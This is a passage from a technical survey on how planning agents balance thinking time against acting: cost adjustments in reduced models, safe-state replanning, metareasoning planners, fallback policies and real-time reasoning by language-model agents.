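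### Changing the costs instead of the outcomes

The 2018 paper on portfolios also describes a way to account for a danger without adding any outcomes to the model. The planner adjusts the cost of each action to reflect what the model leaves out:

$$C'(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \sum_{s' \in \theta'(s,a)} T'(s,a,s')\,V^*(s')$$

Suppose the best expected cost of reaching the goal is 10 from the next stretch of sidewalk and 30 from the street. A fast step costs 1 and a slow step 2. In the full model, the expected total cost is $1 + 0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 30 = 13$ for a fast step and $2 + 0.98 \times 10 + 0.02 \times 30 = 12.4$ for a slow one. If the reduced model leaves out sliding, the adjusted costs are $13 - 10 = 3$ for a fast step and $12.4 - 10 = 2.4$ for a slow one. The planner now chooses to go slowly even though its model contains no slides.

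Saisubramanian and colleagues prove that this adjustment leads to the best action as long as the goal is reachable in the reduced model. But computing it exactly may require solving the full problem first, so they learn approximate adjustments from small solved problems. In the sailing domain, a 0/1 model with approximate adjustments was almost optimal on most problems and still saved time.

Adjusted costs make a slide less likely, but the robot has an action for the street only if the model includes the slide. It therefore makes sense to use both techniques.

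### Later work on incomplete models

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein returned to the choice of outcomes in *Adaptive Outcome Selection for Planning With Reduced Models*, a 2019 conference paper listed in Oregon State University's *Refereed Conferences/ Journals/ Workshop/ Technical Magazine Articles*. Saisubramanian's thesis proposal, *Adaptive Modeling for Risk-Aware Decision Making*, describes the general aim as a model that fully accounts for a known set of risks. The risks must be known because a selector can add an outcome such as a slide to the reduced model only if the full model contains it.

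Saisubramanian later studied effects that even the developers' fullest model omits. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes driverless cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the street. The designers had programmed the cars not to hit obstacles but hadn't programmed in the knowledge that the cars could edge forward and startle the birds. They later added it. Keeping more outcomes from the old model wouldn't have solved the problem, because that model didn't include the birds flying away.

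According to that paper, a side effect can also be rare overall but common in a few settings, so the sampling step can miss it. If a sidewalk is icy only outside one building, random walks that start elsewhere will give a low estimate for the sidewalk as a whole. The program needs samples from that spot to find the danger.

An agent can also learn about side effects after deployment. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022), the agent collects feedback from people or explores by itself, learns a penalty for each side effect, and replans with the penalties included. The penalties can vary in size, whereas the 2019 label could only be true or false. The agent still puts its assigned task first, and a setting called slack limits how much performance it may give up to avoid side effects. If the fastest route takes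 100 seconds and the slack is 10 seconds, the agent can choose a route with a lower penalty only if it takes 110 seconds or less.

This approach deliberately excludes catastrophic side effects. The restriction is sensible because a robot shouldn't have to learn that a street is dangerous by being hit by a car, and because a fixed slack might rule out the only safe route. As a result, the later method handles differences in severity better but can't replace detailed planning near a railway track.

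The same paper proposes changing the environment, which can remove even side effects that the agent couldn't otherwise avoid. It mentions that Amazon covered skylights in its warehouses to reduce glare for its robots. Similarly, a railing along the kerb would stop the sidewalk robot from sliding into the street, so a model that leaves out sliding would be accurate.

Other researchers build more of the model while the robot is operating. In *Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning with Uncertainty and Risk Awareness*, a 2024 paper on robot planning, the robot can simulate its controllers up to 1,000 times before each real step. While it learns its model, it uses determinized plans, and the cost of an outcome depends on the outcome's estimated probability. If all 1,000 simulations tested the same action, they would almost certainly reveal an outcome with a 1% probability, which thirty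 samples would usually miss. But running them takes time, so this is a poor option if the robot is already in the street.

Adding detail isn't always possible, however. *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the term "model inadequacy" for errors that remain even with enough training data, for example because a neural network is too small to represent how the world behaves. Only a more expressive model can remove these errors, and building one may be impractical.

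## Reaching a safe state before replanning

Even if the sidewalk robot has an action ready when it slides into the street, it may need a new plan for the rest of its trip. It should usually get back to the sidewalk before computing one. Lin's agent did something similar in the Traps world, leaving the high-penalty first cell before doing most of its thinking.

In 2020, Chrpa and colleagues turned this idea into a method for whole trips. The agent travels from one safe state to the next and replans only when it arrives. Between safe states, it follows short action sequences that no event in its model can disrupt.

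### Plans that events can't disrupt

A robust plan is a sequence of actions that reaches its goal whatever events occur. In Chrpa and colleagues' model, the agent and the environment take turns. The agent takes one action or does nothing, and then any set of compatible events may happen. With ten independent events, a turn can have up to $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ results, and five turns can have more than $10^{15}$.

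The planner avoids listing all of these by relying only on facts that no event could have changed. Let $\text{pre}(a_i)$ be the facts that action $a_i$ requires, and $p^-_{i-1}$ the facts that events might have made false before it. The plan is robust if

$$\text{pre}(a_i) \cap p^-_{i-1} = \emptyset \quad \text{for every } i$$

and if no event could have undone the goal by the end. For example, an underwater vehicle can enter a cell only if the cell is free, so a robust plan never sends it into a cell that a ship might have reached by then.

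A ship could be in more and more places as time passes, so robust plans are usually short. The method therefore needs safe states that are close together.

### A cap on unsafe actions in a row

Chrpa and colleagues call an action unsafe if it can leave the agent in an unsafe state. The planner starts with $d$ credits. Each unsafe action uses up one credit, and each safe action restores all $d$. With $d = 1$, a plan cannot contain two unsafe actions in a row. If the planner finds no such plan, it tries $d = 2$, and so on up to a preset maximum.

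The planner first looks for a robust plan all the way to the goal. If there isn't one, it makes a capped plan that ignores events, and the agent follows it like this:

1. The planner finds the longest opening part of the plan that is robust from the current state and ends in a safe state. The agent carries it out.
2. If no opening part qualifies, the planner looks for a robust detour to the next safe state on the plan.
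3. If it finds no detour, the agent waits for one step.
4. The agent observes where everything is now, and the process repeats.

An agent that starts in a safe state ends every round in a safe state. It may pass through unsafe states, but only during a sequence that the planner has already checked, so it never has to stop in an unsafe state to think.

In one example, an underwater vehicle has to collect samples around a grid and return to its starting point. A ship follows a fixed path through the grid and destroys the vehicle if they collide. The vehicle's plan crosses the ship's path in two places. At the bottom of the grid, the ship needs eight steps to reach the crossing and the vehicle needs only five to get across, so the vehicle crosses. On the left, the ship could arrive in time to hit the vehicle, so the vehicle first stops in a safe state and checks where the ship is. The ship can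 only move forwards, so the planner finds a robust detour that passes behind it.

This turn-taking model doesn't count the time the vehicle spends planning. If planning the bottom crossing took four steps, the ship would be only four steps away when planning finished, and the vehicle would still need five to cross. The vehicle would be unharmed, because it planned in a safe state, but its plan would be out of date. To prevent this, the planner could plan around where the ship will be when planning ends.

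### Results on twelve problems

Chrpa and colleagues tested the method on six problems with underwater vehicles and ships and six versions of the game with shrinking platforms. They ran each method 100 times on each problem. The table gives the range of success rates.

| Method | When it replans | Ships | Platforms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary replanning | When the next action is impossible | 49–98% | 1–24% |
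| Ordinary replanning | After every event | 47–93% | 0–15% |
| "Dangerousness" | When the next action would leave a possible dead end less than two steps away | 80–100% | 83–100% |
| Safe state to safe state | Only in safe states | 100% | 100% |

On the two hardest platform problems, ordinary replanning succeeded in at most 3 of 100 runs. Agents that replanned after every event did worse on ten of the twelve problems than agents that replanned only when stuck. On the largest ship problems, they also spent around 40 seconds planning, compared with about one second for agents that replanned only when stuck.

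The "dangerousness" method sends the agent to the closest safe state when a dead end is too near. On the platforms, its successful runs took between 61 and 153 actions on average, compared with 16 to 58 for the new method. Even a large platform is close to the danger limit, so the agent often had to break off a crossing. Chrpa and colleagues also tried a planner that prepares a response to every possible event. It solved one of the twelve problems in 987 seconds and none of the others within half an hour.

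The perfect score follows from the guarantee, because the simulated ships and platforms behaved only in ways the model allowed. The experiment therefore shows that the method can reach the goal without taking risks, but it doesn't test what happens if the model leaves out an event.

### Waiting that may never end

The agent can get stuck in a safe state forever. Suppose it has to cross three shrinking platforms in a row. A large platform can vanish after three changes, so the third platform might disappear while the agent is standing on it. No robust plan exists, so the agent never sets out.

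The agent could still get across by reacting as the platforms change size. It steps onto the first platform while that platform is large or medium, and continues only if the second is at least medium and the third is large. Otherwise it waits, and if the first platform becomes small, it steps back. This works if the platforms eventually reach the right sizes, but the agent has to make decisions in an unsafe state. It can do so safely only if it has worked out its reactions beforehand. Where safe states are far apart, Chrpa and colleagues suggest methods that maximize the chance of success instead.

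In 2021, Chrpa and colleagues tried to avoid routes on which the agent would wait for a safe moment that never comes. In their example, an underwater vehicle has to cross a small grid while a ship wanders up and down the middle column. The ship is never more than one cell from the middle row, so crossing there is never safe, but the vehicle can cross safely in the bottom row when the ship is at the top. Both routes contain a single unsafe action, so the cap doesn't distinguish between them, but the 2021 method chooses the bottom row.

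That method assumes that every possible event has a nonzero probability, so the ship will reach the top eventually, but perhaps not soon. If the way has an independent 1% chance of being clear at each step, the vehicle waits 100 steps on average and has a 5% chance of waiting about 300 or more.

Chrpa and Karpas make the waiting explicit in *On Verifying Linear Execution Strategies in Planning Against Nature*. Their program checks a plan from an ordinary planner and gives each action a condition for when it may start, such as "wait until the ship has left". In *On Generating Robust Plans and Linear Execution Strategies in Planning Against Nature* (2025), they generate such plans directly.

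These later papers also allow any finite number of events between two actions. A ship could then cross the whole grid before the vehicle's next move, so comparing eight steps with five no longer justifies a crossing. But if a plan is robust in this stricter sense, the agent can safely stop to think in any state along it, for any length of time, because the rest of the plan still reaches the goal whatever happens after each action.

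Earlier planning methods kept the agent safe by making pessimistic assumptions about events, but these assumptions sometimes caused them to miss a robust plan that existed. In *Complete and Optimal Robust Planning Against Nature*, Chrpa and Karpas give the example of a ship with too little fuel to reach a vehicle's route. The older method ignores that moving uses fuel, so it treats the route as dangerous. In tests with such ships and with dogs on leashes, it wrongly classified all nine solvable problems as unsolvable.

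Their new method finds a robust plan whenever one exists, but it may have to work out exactly whether events can change a given fact. They prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. The improved version took up to about three minutes on the nine problems, whereas the older method gave its wrong answers in under 0.3 seconds. An agent could wait three minutes for a plan in a safe place, but not in the street.

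### Staying put to search further

An agent in a safe place still has to decide whether thinking there is worth the delay. *Metareasoning in Real-Time Heuristic Search* (O'Ceallaigh and Ruml, 2015) addresses this with a planner called Mo'RTS, which aims to minimize the total time the agent takes to reach its goal, including any time it spends standing still to plan.

Mo'RTS works in problems that have an identity action, which takes time but leaves the agent's situation unchanged. If this action takes $t_{\text{identity}}$ and $B$ is the time that further search is expected to save, the agent stays where it is when

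$$B > t_{\text{identity}}$$

For example, suppose route A takes 20 seconds. Route B takes either 16 or 28, with equal probability, and a search would show which. Without searching, the agent takes A, because B averages 22. Searching gives it a 50% chance of saving 4 seconds, so the expected saving is $B = 2$ seconds. It should stay if the search takes one second and leave if it takes three.

Mo'RTS describes each estimate with a bell curve and predicts how far further search might move it. The closer the search is likely to get to the goal, the more the estimate can change. The formula in the 2015 paper gives the opposite relationship, but Cserna, Ruml and Frank reversed it in a later restatement. O'Ceallaigh and Ruml found that the bell curve was a remarkably poor approximation and were surprised that the method worked so well.

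They tested it on four simple mazes. The table compares it with A*, which plans the whole route before moving, and with LSS-LRTA*, the standard planner from the traffic tests, which keeps moving while it searches. A pause takes as long as a move, and every method must search once before its first move.

| Maze | A*: total time | LSS-LRTA*: total time | Mo'RTS: total time | Mo'RTS: pauses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
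| Nested dead-end pockets | 166 | 3,500 | 241 | 82 |
| One long wall | 102 | 523 | 140 | 62 |
| Small scattered obstacles | 29,578 | 3,195 | 2,997 | 1 |
| Winding corridor with a quicker way round | 177 | 382 | 161 | 6 |

Mo'RTS paused often where the obvious direction was misleading, but where mistakes were easy to correct, it did not pause after the first search. A* took more than 27,000 time units to find the perfect route through the scattered obstacles and saved only about 600 moves.

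Mo'RTS also decides how much of a plan to commit to. If the next choice is uncertain at some point in the plan, it can commit to the actions up to that point and search again from there. In larger tests, pausing helped most on a sliding-tile puzzle, and committing to fewer actions helped most in a traffic game where the agent couldn't pause. Mo'RTS matched the better of these techniques in each test.

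The rule counts only lost time, so it is suitable only after the agent has reached a safe place.

### Slowing down before a choice that can't be undone

An agent that can't stop, or can't stop safely where it is, may still be able to slow down, like a driver who needs to read a map before a motorway exit. Cserna, Ruml and Frank (2017) built a planner called Slo'RTS on this idea in *Planning Time to Think*. They proved that conventional real-time planners with a consistent estimate of the remaining distance always take the fastest known path to any state they have explored. Slo'RTS can choose a slower path to give the agent more time to plan as it travels.

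For each action $a$ that the agent could take now, Slo'RTS considers the two best choices that would follow. Let $X_{a1}$ and $X_{a2}$ be the total times that the planner will estimate for them after searching throughout $a$. It takes the action with the smallest

$$E_a = \mathbb{E}\big[\min(X_{a1}, X_{a2})\big]$$

A slower action adds to both times but gives the planner longer to find out which choice is better.

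Suppose the driver can reach the junction in 5 seconds or slow down and take 8. Exit A then takes another 40 seconds. Exit B takes either 20 or 70, with equal probability, and the driver has time to find out which only by slowing down. At full speed, the best choice is A, for a total of $5 + 40 = 45$ seconds. After slowing down, the driver takes B if it is quick and A otherwise, so the expected total is

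$$8 + \tfrac{1}{2}(20 + 40) = 38$$

and slowing down is better. If B took either 35 or 55 seconds, its average would still be 45, but slowing down would give an expected total of 45.5, slightly worse than driving at full speed. The driver should slow down only if the extra planning could reveal a large enough saving.

Cserna and colleagues tested the rule in three artificial situations. Slo'RTS went fast when both choices were well understood, or when both were uncertain but too similar for the decision to matter much. It slowed down when one was well understood and the other might be much better.

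The next test used grids that resemble a motorway with a series of exits and no way to turn back. Slo'RTS slowed down before the exits and reached the goal sooner than LSS-LRTA*, which always goes fast. The test didn't include a planner that always goes slowly, so it doesn't show how much Slo'RTS gained from choosing where to slow down. Slo'RTS also looks only one action ahead, so it may start slowing down too late for a decision that needs a lot of planning.

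Going slowly would also make the sidewalk robot slide less often. Slo'RTS accounts for this benefit only if the cost it minimizes includes the danger of sliding.

*Learning Robot Metareasoning* (2026) applies a related idea to real-time robot control. The robot can commit to its current actions for longer, which gives the planner more time to compute a better plan for what comes next.

### When waiting makes plans expire

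Waiting can also remove options. A traveller at home may be in no physical danger, but home isn't a safe state to wait in if the last train is about to leave, because the traveller will soon be unable to reach the destination. The 2020 method for moving between safe states doesn't represent such deadlines, and Chrpa and colleagues list planning with explicit timelines as future work.

Elboher and colleagues study such cases with an agent that has to reach an airport terminal within 30 minutes. It has two unfinished plans:

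- The train leaves in 6 minutes and takes 22. There is a 20% chance that the agent will then need a 10-minute bus ride, which would make it late. The planner needs 8 minutes to work out the details.
- A taxi takes 2 minutes to call and 20 to get there. Paying takes either 1 minute or 10, with equal probability. The planner needs either 4 minutes or 8, also with equal probability.

If the agent must finish planning before it acts, it can't use the train, which leaves too soon. The taxi works only if planning takes 4 minutes and paying takes 1, so the chance of success is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 25\%$.

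An agent that can act before it has finished planning does much better. It works on the taxi plan for four minutes and calls a taxi if it finds that the plan will succeed. Otherwise it boards the train and plans the rest on the way. Its chance of success is

$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.8 = 85\%$$

Taking the train without considering the taxi would succeed 80% of the time, so most of the improvement comes from being able to board early. The four minutes of planning add the remaining five percentage points without causing a delay, since the train is still at the platform.

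In the general model, the agent has several partial plans and divides its computing time among them. Each plan begins with known actions, and once the agent takes an action, it can no longer use any plan that doesn't begin with that action. The agent tries to maximize its chance of completing at least one plan in time. *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning* (2024) applies this kind of metareasoning to robots that must plan both their tasks and their movements.

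Elboher and colleagues show that finding the best policy is NP-hard even when the deadlines are known, so no known method is fast in every case. With known deadlines, they give faster methods for two special cases, one where each plan begins with only a few known actions and one where the agent could delay every plan by the same amount. In both cases, the running time grows polynomially with the number of plans and time steps.

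They also prove that, when the deadlines are known, at least one best policy is "lazy", meaning that it delays each action as long as it can without being late. This makes sense if acting closes off options and waiting does no harm before the deadline. But a lazy agent has no margin for error. If a truck is reversing towards a car and the car estimates the collision time one second too late, waiting until the last moment means the car will move too late to avoid being hit.

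Elboher and colleagues tested planning methods on problems based on a sliding-tile puzzle with a deadline, where each move took one, two or three time units. Methods that had to finish planning before acting did worse as moves got slower. Methods that could start acting early handled slower moves much better, and several of them ran fast enough for a planner to use repeatedly. Computing the best policy exactly was feasible only when there were just two partial plans.

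### Committing to an action early

These experiments used the metareasoning model on its own. *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks* builds the idea into a working planner, which is harder because the planner's estimates can be badly wrong early in a search. A mistake about what to search next wastes a little time, but taking the wrong action can make the goal unreachable.

The 2024 model therefore includes the possibility that further search will improve the estimates. This makes the best policy too hard to compute, because the work can grow exponentially with the number of time steps. If the model allows only one early decision and one informative computation, the running time is proportional to $T^2 n^4 O$, where $T$ is the number of time steps, $n$ the number of partial plans and $O$ the number of possible search results. With $T = 100$ and $n = O = 10$, that is about a billion operations,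 too slow for a decision the planner has to make repeatedly.

The planner uses a simpler rule based on this special case. It estimates $P_{\text{wait}}$, the chance of success if the agent doesn't act yet, and $P_a$, the chance if it takes action $a$ now. The agent takes the most promising action if

$$P_a > P_{\text{wait}} + \delta$$

where $\delta$ is a margin for error. The planner must also have explored at least ten states following that action and have at least ten others still to explore.

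Suppose the agent has a 60% chance of success if it waits and a 68% chance if it acts now. It keeps searching if the margin $\delta$ is 10 points, and acts if $\delta$ is 2.5 points. If an action looks promising but the planner has barely explored it, the margin is only half of $\delta$. When an action exceeds this smaller margin, the agent doesn't start it yet, but the planner concentrates its search on plans that begin with it.

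The main test was a simulated factory from a RoboCup competition, with one to three robots and computers of different speeds. On slow computers, versions of the planner that could commit early solved many more problems than the version that couldn't. The advantage shrank on faster computers because the planner more often had time to finish a complete plan.

When the required number of explored states fell from ten to one, planners that committed early did worse on fast computers than the planner that never committed early. Acting on little evidence hurt performance when the agent had time to gather more. In a second set of problems, about a robot making office deliveries, nearly every planner solved nearly every problem, so committing early made little difference. Neither test used real robots or included actions that fail or take longer than expected.

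### Move, stay, slow down or commit

Which option is best depends on how the risk changes over time. Suppose the robot in the street can return to the kerb with a 2% risk of a collision on the way, while standing still carries a 5% risk per second. The risk of moving is the same however long the robot then thinks, but the risk of staying keeps growing. The two are equal after

$$\frac{\ln 0.98}{\ln 0.95} \approx 0.4 \text{ seconds}$$

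If the planner reliably finishes sooner than that, the robot should stay where it is and plan. Otherwise it should move to the sidewalk first. Once there, it should keep planning only while it expects further planning to save more time than it takes.

An aircraft that can't hover, or a car on a motorway, may have nowhere to stop before its next important choice. It should slow down if that is safe and the extra time could change a decision that would be hard to reverse.

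Committing early is best when an option is about to disappear and the agent can't finish planning in time. A car with a truck reversing towards it should move out of the way at once and work out its route afterwards. Before moving, it only needs to know that the place it is moving to isn't another dead end.

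## Acting on a fallback policy while planning continues

A car with a truck reversing towards it has to move before it has worked out a route. An agent can prepare for such moments by running a fast, ready-made fallback policy alongside a slower planner. The fallback policy supplies an action whenever one is due, while the planner looks for something better. Pineda and Zilberstein's continual planning also lets an agent plan while it moves, but only if its current plan has an action for the situation. A fallback policy can supply an action even when the plan has none.

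### What the agent does in the meantime

An agent that thinks in a changing world is always doing something else too, even if it is only standing still. Let $f(s)$ be the fallback policy's action in state $s$, and let $p^f_n(s)$ be the probability that following this policy for $n$ steps leads to a dead end. The formula is the same as for waiting, with $f(s)$ in place of NOP:

$$p^f_{n+1}(s) = \sum_{s'} T(s,f(s),s')\,p^f_n(s')$$

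Whether an agent can safely deliberate in a given state can depend on its fallback policy. Standing still is dangerous for the robot in the street but harmless on the sidewalk, where continuing at high speed is riskier. A car on a motorway is usually safer staying in its lane than stopping, at least until the road bends.

### A gate that decides how long to plan

Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, trained agents to choose their own planning time in computer games. Each agent has three parts:

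- A reflex policy, which is the fallback, uses a neural network to pick an action in about two milliseconds.
- A planner uses the same network but also simulates possible continuations, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. It finds better actions if it runs more simulations.
- A gate, which is a small additional network, looks at the current state and chooses how many frames, $k$, the planner can use.

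In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, $k$ ranges from 1 to 4. A frame lasts about a ninth of a second, long enough for 32 simulations. If the gate chooses $k = 4$, the reflex policy controls the agent for three frames, and the agent takes the planner's action in the fourth. The planner first simulates those three reflex actions, so it plans from the state the agent will be in when the plan is ready.

The gate learns to maximize

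$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \gamma^j r_{t+j} + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k})\Big]$$

where $r_{t+j}$ is the reward in each frame and $\gamma$ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. The formula has no separate penalty for thinking. As in Lin's model, delay matters only because of what happens during it.

Ignoring $\gamma$, suppose a quick action would put Pac-Man in a position worth 50 points. Planning for four frames would earn 2 points along the way and lead to a position worth 55, but a ghost might catch Pac-Man first and leave it with nothing. If the probability of being caught is $p$, planning longer is better when $57(1-p) > 50$, which means $p$ is below about 12%.

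Deciding how long to think also takes time, which could start the infinite regress that Horvitz described. The gate avoids this in practice because its decision takes a single pass through a small network, which requires orders of magnitude less computation than a search. Most of the metareasoning happens in training. Muppidi and colleagues trained the planner first, then kept it fixed while the gate learned by trial and error from the game's rewards.

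The table compares the gate with the best agent that always plans for the same number of frames. Each score is an average over 100 games.

| Game | Best fixed planning time | Score with fixed time | Score with gate | Improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pac-Man | 3 frames | 2,149 | 2,370 | 10% |
| Tetris | 3 frames | 27.6 | 45.6 | 65% |
| Snake | 1 frame | 14.91 | 16.54 | 11% |

The planner averages 32 simulations per frame whatever the value of $k$, so the gate's gains come from running them at better moments.

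Muppidi and colleagues also tested versions of the board games Hex and Go in which the board stays still but each player's clock runs down. When the clock ran out, the reflex policy took over. The gate again did better than any fixed amount of planning. They found that Hex became easier for the gate when running out of time meant losing at once instead, because it could win largely by managing its clock carefully.

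### Urgent states and difficult states

The gate chose short plans in some dangerous states and long plans in others. In Pac-Man, it usually chose one frame when a ghost was close and four when the nearest ghost was far away. In Tetris, it almost always chose one frame when the board was nearly empty, and two or four when the board was a quarter full or more. In Snake, it chose longer plans when the snake had few safe ways to continue. Just after the snake had eaten and grown, the share of three-frame plans rose from 3.2% to 13.5%.

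One of the paper's captions describes this as planning deeply when the state is "dangerous or constrained". That fits Tetris and Snake, but the Pac-Man results show the opposite. The value of computation explains the difference, since it rises with the benefit of a better plan and falls with the harm done by delay. A crowded Tetris board is difficult, so a better plan helps a lot, and the piece may fall only three rows during three frames of thought. A nearby ghost makes the situation urgent, because it may catch Pac-Man within three frames.

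A rule such as "think longer when in danger" would therefore be wrong for an agent that meets both urgent dangers and difficult ones. If a state is both urgent and difficult, neither a quick action nor a long plan is likely to work well, and the agent would have done better to avoid it.

### The quality of the fallback

The planner's action also depends on where the reflex policy has left the agent. In Tetris with four frames of planning, an agent scored 69.0 with a network trained at $k = 1$ and 3.6 with one trained at $k = 2$. This comparison doesn't isolate the reflex policy, because the same network also guides the search. But Muppidi and colleagues argue that a stronger network helps partly because it leaves the agent in a better position when the planned action arrives.

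They also ran the game and the planner on separate processors without retraining the gate. At nine frames per second, scores stayed close to those in simulation. But on the slowest hardware, with Tetris running at twelve frames per second, the planner missed about half its deadlines. When the planner misses a deadline, the reflex policy has to act for longer than the gate allotted, and the game may be in a state the search didn't predict by the time the plan arrives.

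The search can predict that state only if it has a perfect simulator of the game, including what the reflex policy will do. Muppidi and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation. Nobody has such a simulator for a robot among pedestrians.

### Language models under time pressure

Language models reason by generating text, so their delays can be much longer than a few frames. At the speed measured in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a DeepSeek model needed about six minutes to generate 8,000 tokens, or pieces of words.

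The Real-Time Reasoning Gym test environment contains three games that move on after a fixed number of tokens, whether or not the agent has chosen an action. If it hasn't, the game applies a default action. In Freeway, where the player crosses lanes of traffic, and in Snake, the default is to keep moving in the same direction. In Overcooked, where the agent and a partner prepare soup, the default is to stand idle. These defaults ignore the situation. Standing idle in Overcooked only loses time, but a snake that keeps going straight will eventually hit something.

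Wen and colleagues compared three designs:

- A reactive agent uses DeepSeek's V3 model to choose an action at every step after little or no reasoning.
- A planning agent uses the R1 model to reason for as long as it needs, across several steps of the game, and then carries out a series of actions.
- AgileThinker runs both models at once. R1 keeps reasoning, and towards the end of each step V3 chooses an action based on the latest state of the game and whatever R1 has written so far.

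R1's reasoning can be useful before it finishes. For example, R1 may have already inferred that the nearest piece of food is in a trap.

As the time per step fell from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, the planning agent's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.92 to 0.05, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.90 to 0.58. The reactive agent coped with time pressure, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 when the games got harder, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50.

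Counting tokens makes the test independent of hardware, but it is only a stand-in for time. Wen and colleagues therefore repeated it with a real clock and six minutes per step, and found the same ranking for AgileThinker:

| Game | AgileThinker | Reactive agent | Planning agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overcooked | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Freeway | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Snake | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

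V3 and R1 are well behind today's best models, so these scores are a poor guide to what current agents could achieve. With a faster model, the game would also have to run faster to show the same effect.

AgileThinker's performance still depends on how its designers divide the time. With 8,000 tokens per step, it did best when V3 had about 5,000 of them in Freeway and about 2,000 in the other two games. With only 500, V3 couldn't make good use of R1's reasoning, and scores were low. A fallback policy can therefore be too fast to use what the planner has already found.

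A simpler idea is to cut off the slow model's reasoning when time runs out. This scored 0.01, compared with 0.39 for the reactive agent, because an interrupted R1 usually produced no useful action. R1 wasn't an anytime algorithm in Dean and Boddy's sense. Wen and colleagues also had R1 write a short program that could choose actions from new observations, in effect its own fallback policy. This helped in Freeway, which has a simple solution, but not in the other two games.

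### Plans based on old observations

In one game of Snake, the planning agent crashed into a wall because it had based its plan on a stale observation, from before the snake moved to a new position. More reasoning wouldn't have corrected this error and would have made the observation even older.

Muppidi and colleagues' planner handles stale observations by predicting where the agent will be. AgileThinker gives a second model the latest state. An agent could also pass new observations to the planner while the planner is still reasoning, but language models don't necessarily use them well.

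*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with mathematics and programming problems, adding a necessary correction while a model was reasoning. Performance fell by up to 60% when the correction came late. Some models doubted the correction and went on solving the original problem, even though they had been told to expect updates. With a short note confirming the correction, this issue went away on two easier sets of mathematics problems but only partly on harder ones. When models were instead told to hurry, some abandoned their reasoning almost immediately, and accuracy on hard problems fell by up to 30%.

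These models had learned to reason about problems that don't change. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small language model, with four billion parameters, under time pressure instead. Their method has three components:

1. The model practises in games that keep moving while it reasons. If it hasn't chosen an action when the game moves on, it takes no action for that step.
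2. Each new state of the game goes into the model's context as soon as it appears, even in the middle of a line of reasoning. The model can then change its mind before it acts.
3. Training starts with 1,600 tokens per step and gradually speeds up.

If $\Delta_{\text{start}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{end}}$ are the numbers of tokens per step at the start and end of training, the number at training step $n$ is

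$$\Delta_n = \Delta_{\text{start}}\,\rho^{\lfloor n/40 \rfloor}, \qquad \rho = \left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{end}}}{\Delta_{\text{start}}}\right)^{40/640}$$

Training lasts 640 steps, and the allowance shrinks every 40 steps. To get from 1,600 tokens to 50, it has to shrink by about a fifth each time.

The next table shows the share of available reward the model earned in Snake as Schneider and colleagues added components one at a time. The new task is a variant of the game that the model never saw in training.

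| Training method | Familiar tasks, 200 tokens per step | 100 tokens | 50 tokens | New task, 200 tokens per step | 100 tokens | 50 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game waits for the model | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Game keeps moving | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Also new states during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Also gradual speeding up | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

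Practice in a moving game made the largest difference. Giving the model new observations while it reasoned helped a lot on familiar tasks at 200 tokens per step but very little at 50, perhaps because it had so little time to use them. Gradually speeding up the game helped most on familiar tasks under greater time pressure. The table only reports results for adding the components in one order, so it doesn't show how much the gradual speedup would help without the new observations.

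Schneider and colleagues measured how much reward each agent lost across Snake and Frogger, a game about crossing traffic, when the time per step fell from 400 tokens to 50. The agent with all three components lost 18% on familiar tasks and 31% on new ones. An agent trained in games that pause while the agent thinks lost at least 97% on every task. AgileThinker, built on that same agent, lost 60% on familiar tasks and 52% on new ones. Neither of AgileThinker's parts had been trained under time pressure, so these results don't show it at its best.

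### Failing by inaction and failing by action

Schneider and colleagues also looked at why agents failed. An agent can fail by inaction, such as when a car hits it while it is still reasoning, or by action, such as when it steps in front of a car it could see. The table shows the share of games that ended in each way on a new Frogger task, in which the agent had to cross the road and come back. The agent with a fixed limit had to act at every step, even if it had worked out very little.

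| Agent | Tokens per step | Failed by inaction | Failed by action | Won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained in games that wait | 400 | 50.8% | 0% | 49.2% |
| Trained in games that wait | 50 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed limit on reasoning | 400 | 0% | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| Fixed limit on reasoning | 50 | 0% | 75.8% | 24.2% |
| All three components | 400 | 3.4% | 2.0% | 94.6% |
| All three components | 50 | 19.0% | 11.7% | 69.3% |

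The agent trained in games that wait for each move never made a wrong move, but a car hit it every time under the greatest pressure. Testing it only in a game that waits would not have revealed the problem.

The fully trained agent decides when to stop reasoning, but it has no fallback policy. When it reasons for too long, it stays in its lane, and at 50 tokens per step this ended 19% of its games. A reflex to dodge cars might prevent some of these failures, but Schneider and colleagues didn't test one. They also note that their training method requires control over how fast the world moves, which isn't possible outside a simulation.

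### Fallbacks that keep a way out open

Failure has minor consequences in these games. A player hit by a car in Freeway goes back to the start, and an agent whose snake dies can play again. The agents learn from many such failures, but a robot on a real street couldn't safely fail that often.

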